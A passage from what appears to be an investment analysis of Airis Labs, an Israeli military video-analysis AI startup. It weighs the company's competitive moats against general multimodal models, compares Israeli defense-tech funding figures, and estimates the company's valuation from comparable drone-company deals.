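SiliconANGLE notes that many multimodal models use the same design, the transformer, so a rival doesn't need to invent a new kind of AI to compete with Airis. The large AI developers spread their research costs over huge numbers of users, and when one of them sells a better model, every competitor can buy it at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already beats human volunteers by a wide margin on the Video-Index questions. An agency with a few good engineers could connect such a model to a search program and get much of what Airis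 describes.

Airis also benefits from better models if its software lets it swap one model for another. Its descriptions would improve without the company paying for training. But customers would then pay less for the descriptions, and Airis would have to charge for something a general model doesn't include.

Airis Labs' preferred answer is operational data. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, makes a similar argument for Regna AI, which Palantir and the American drone group Ondas announced in October 2026. In Globes' *Ondas, Palantir launch joint AI company* (2026), he says that models trained with operational know-how could outperform advanced general ones. Regna's models will run on computers that the customer controls, including in drones and surveillance systems.

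Karp may be right, but he is also selling such models, and his argument helps Airis only against companies that lack the data. Maven has worked with military footage since 2017, and many Israeli startups' products have been used in the recent wars. Airis's early clips from phones and social media may be rarer, though they will lose value as uniforms, vehicles and cameras change. Agencies normally own the footage they load, so Airis needs their permission to train on it, and its contracts are not public.

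Security approvals offer better protection because they take time and money to obtain, and a company can't get them just by building a clever new model. They protect Airis mainly from newer startups, since Palantir already has access to military networks. A general model can also come in through an approved supplier. Maven uses technology from Anthropic, according to the report on LexisNexis, which calls this a potential complication for wider use of Maven. A company that depends on one outside model can have trouble if its customer and the model's developer have a dispute, so Airis would be safer if it could switch models.

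The product's fit with analysts' daily work is probably the hardest advantage to copy. After two years, an agency may have thousands of linked clips in the system, along with saved searches, access rules and staff who know where the software tends to fail. It would not give these up for a model that scores a few points higher. But Maven's customers have the same reason to stay with Palantir. A careful buyer will also insist on records in a standard format, such as ODNI's, which makes leaving easier.

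Airis's advantage therefore looks fairly durable in agencies that already rely on its software and much weaker elsewhere. The next few years are important for the investors because Airis has to get into enough agencies before general models make the basic product cheap.

### The $60 million in scale

Estimates of Israeli defense-technology funding differ by a factor of three or more, mainly because they count different things:

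| What the estimate covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-technology investment, from the Manufacturers Association of Israel | $360 million | About $1 billion, forecast for the full year |
| Defense, space and quantum companies, from the IVC Research Center | Roughly $850 million | $846 million in the first half |
| Startups that work with the Defense Ministry | More than $1 billion, including acquisitions | Nearly $3 billion in the first half |

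The ministry-linked figure for 2025 includes about $400 million that Ondas spent, mostly on buying Israeli companies. Globes also lists Classiq, a quantum software company that raised $110 million, among the year's standout firms. An investor can learn little from either sum about demand for military video analysis.

All the estimates show a sharp rise in funding. Defense, space and quantum companies' share of Israeli technology funding grew from 3% in 2024 to 11.6% in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Israeli defense, high-tech firms see sharp rise in funding amid conflict* (2026). If IVC's $846 million includes Airis's $31 million Series B, the round made up about 3.7% of it. Airis raised less than 0.1% of the $40.8 billion that Protego counted worldwide in the same six months.

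Investors are also backing fewer, more mature companies. NEWSru.co.il's *Инвестиции в израильские оборонные стартапы бьют рекорды* (2026) reports that the number of Israeli technology funding rounds fell to 86 in the second quarter, the lowest since late 2023, while late-stage funding reached its highest level since 2022. Airis, with three years of history, was mature enough to benefit from this trend.

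Kela, an Israeli startup that connects commercial sensors and AI to military systems, raised much more than Airis in much less time. It started in July 2024 and had raised $100 million about a year later, according to Calcalist's *Gigi Levy-Weiss and Redis co-founder Yiftach Shoolman launch defense tech startup*. Its backers include In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, and Sequoia, whose *Partnering with Kela* makes nearly the same case that Airis's investors make. Sequoia praises Kela's veterans of intelligence units, one of whom ran Palantir's Israeli business, and expects them to sell first in Israel and then to the United States and NATO. The background of Airis's founders is good but evidently not unique.

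Aitan is closer to Airis in size. It came out of stealth in September 2026 with a $41 million round and $54 million in total funding. It makes software for coordinating robots and drones, so it competes with Airis for investors' money and officials' attention more than for contracts.

Two other Israeli deals allow a rough guess at Airis's valuation. The drone maker SpearUAV raised $20 million at a valuation of $80 million, or 25% of its value, and the drone company Heven raised $100 million at $1 billion, or 10%. If Airis's new investors bought a share somewhere between these, the company was worth:

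$31 million / 0.25 = $124 million

$31 million / 0.10 = $310 million

For the investors to triple their money, Airis would have to be worth roughly $370 million to $930 million, or more if it issues new shares. At a valuation of ten times annual revenue, which is generous but possible for a fast-growing software company, it would need sales of $37 million to $93 million a year. That would take one large military program or a great many police and customs contracts.

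The investors could also profit by selling Airis to a larger company well before it reached such revenues. Ondas paid $225 million for Sentrycs, an Israeli anti-drone company, and agreed to pay up to $390 million for another Israeli business, Gate Technologies. Stock market listings and takeovers of startups that work with the defense ministry's researchers were worth a total of over $5 billion in 2026, according to Israel National News. PSG and the other investors need Airis's advantage over general models to last only until someone buys the company, but an agency that builds its archive around the software needs it to last much longer.
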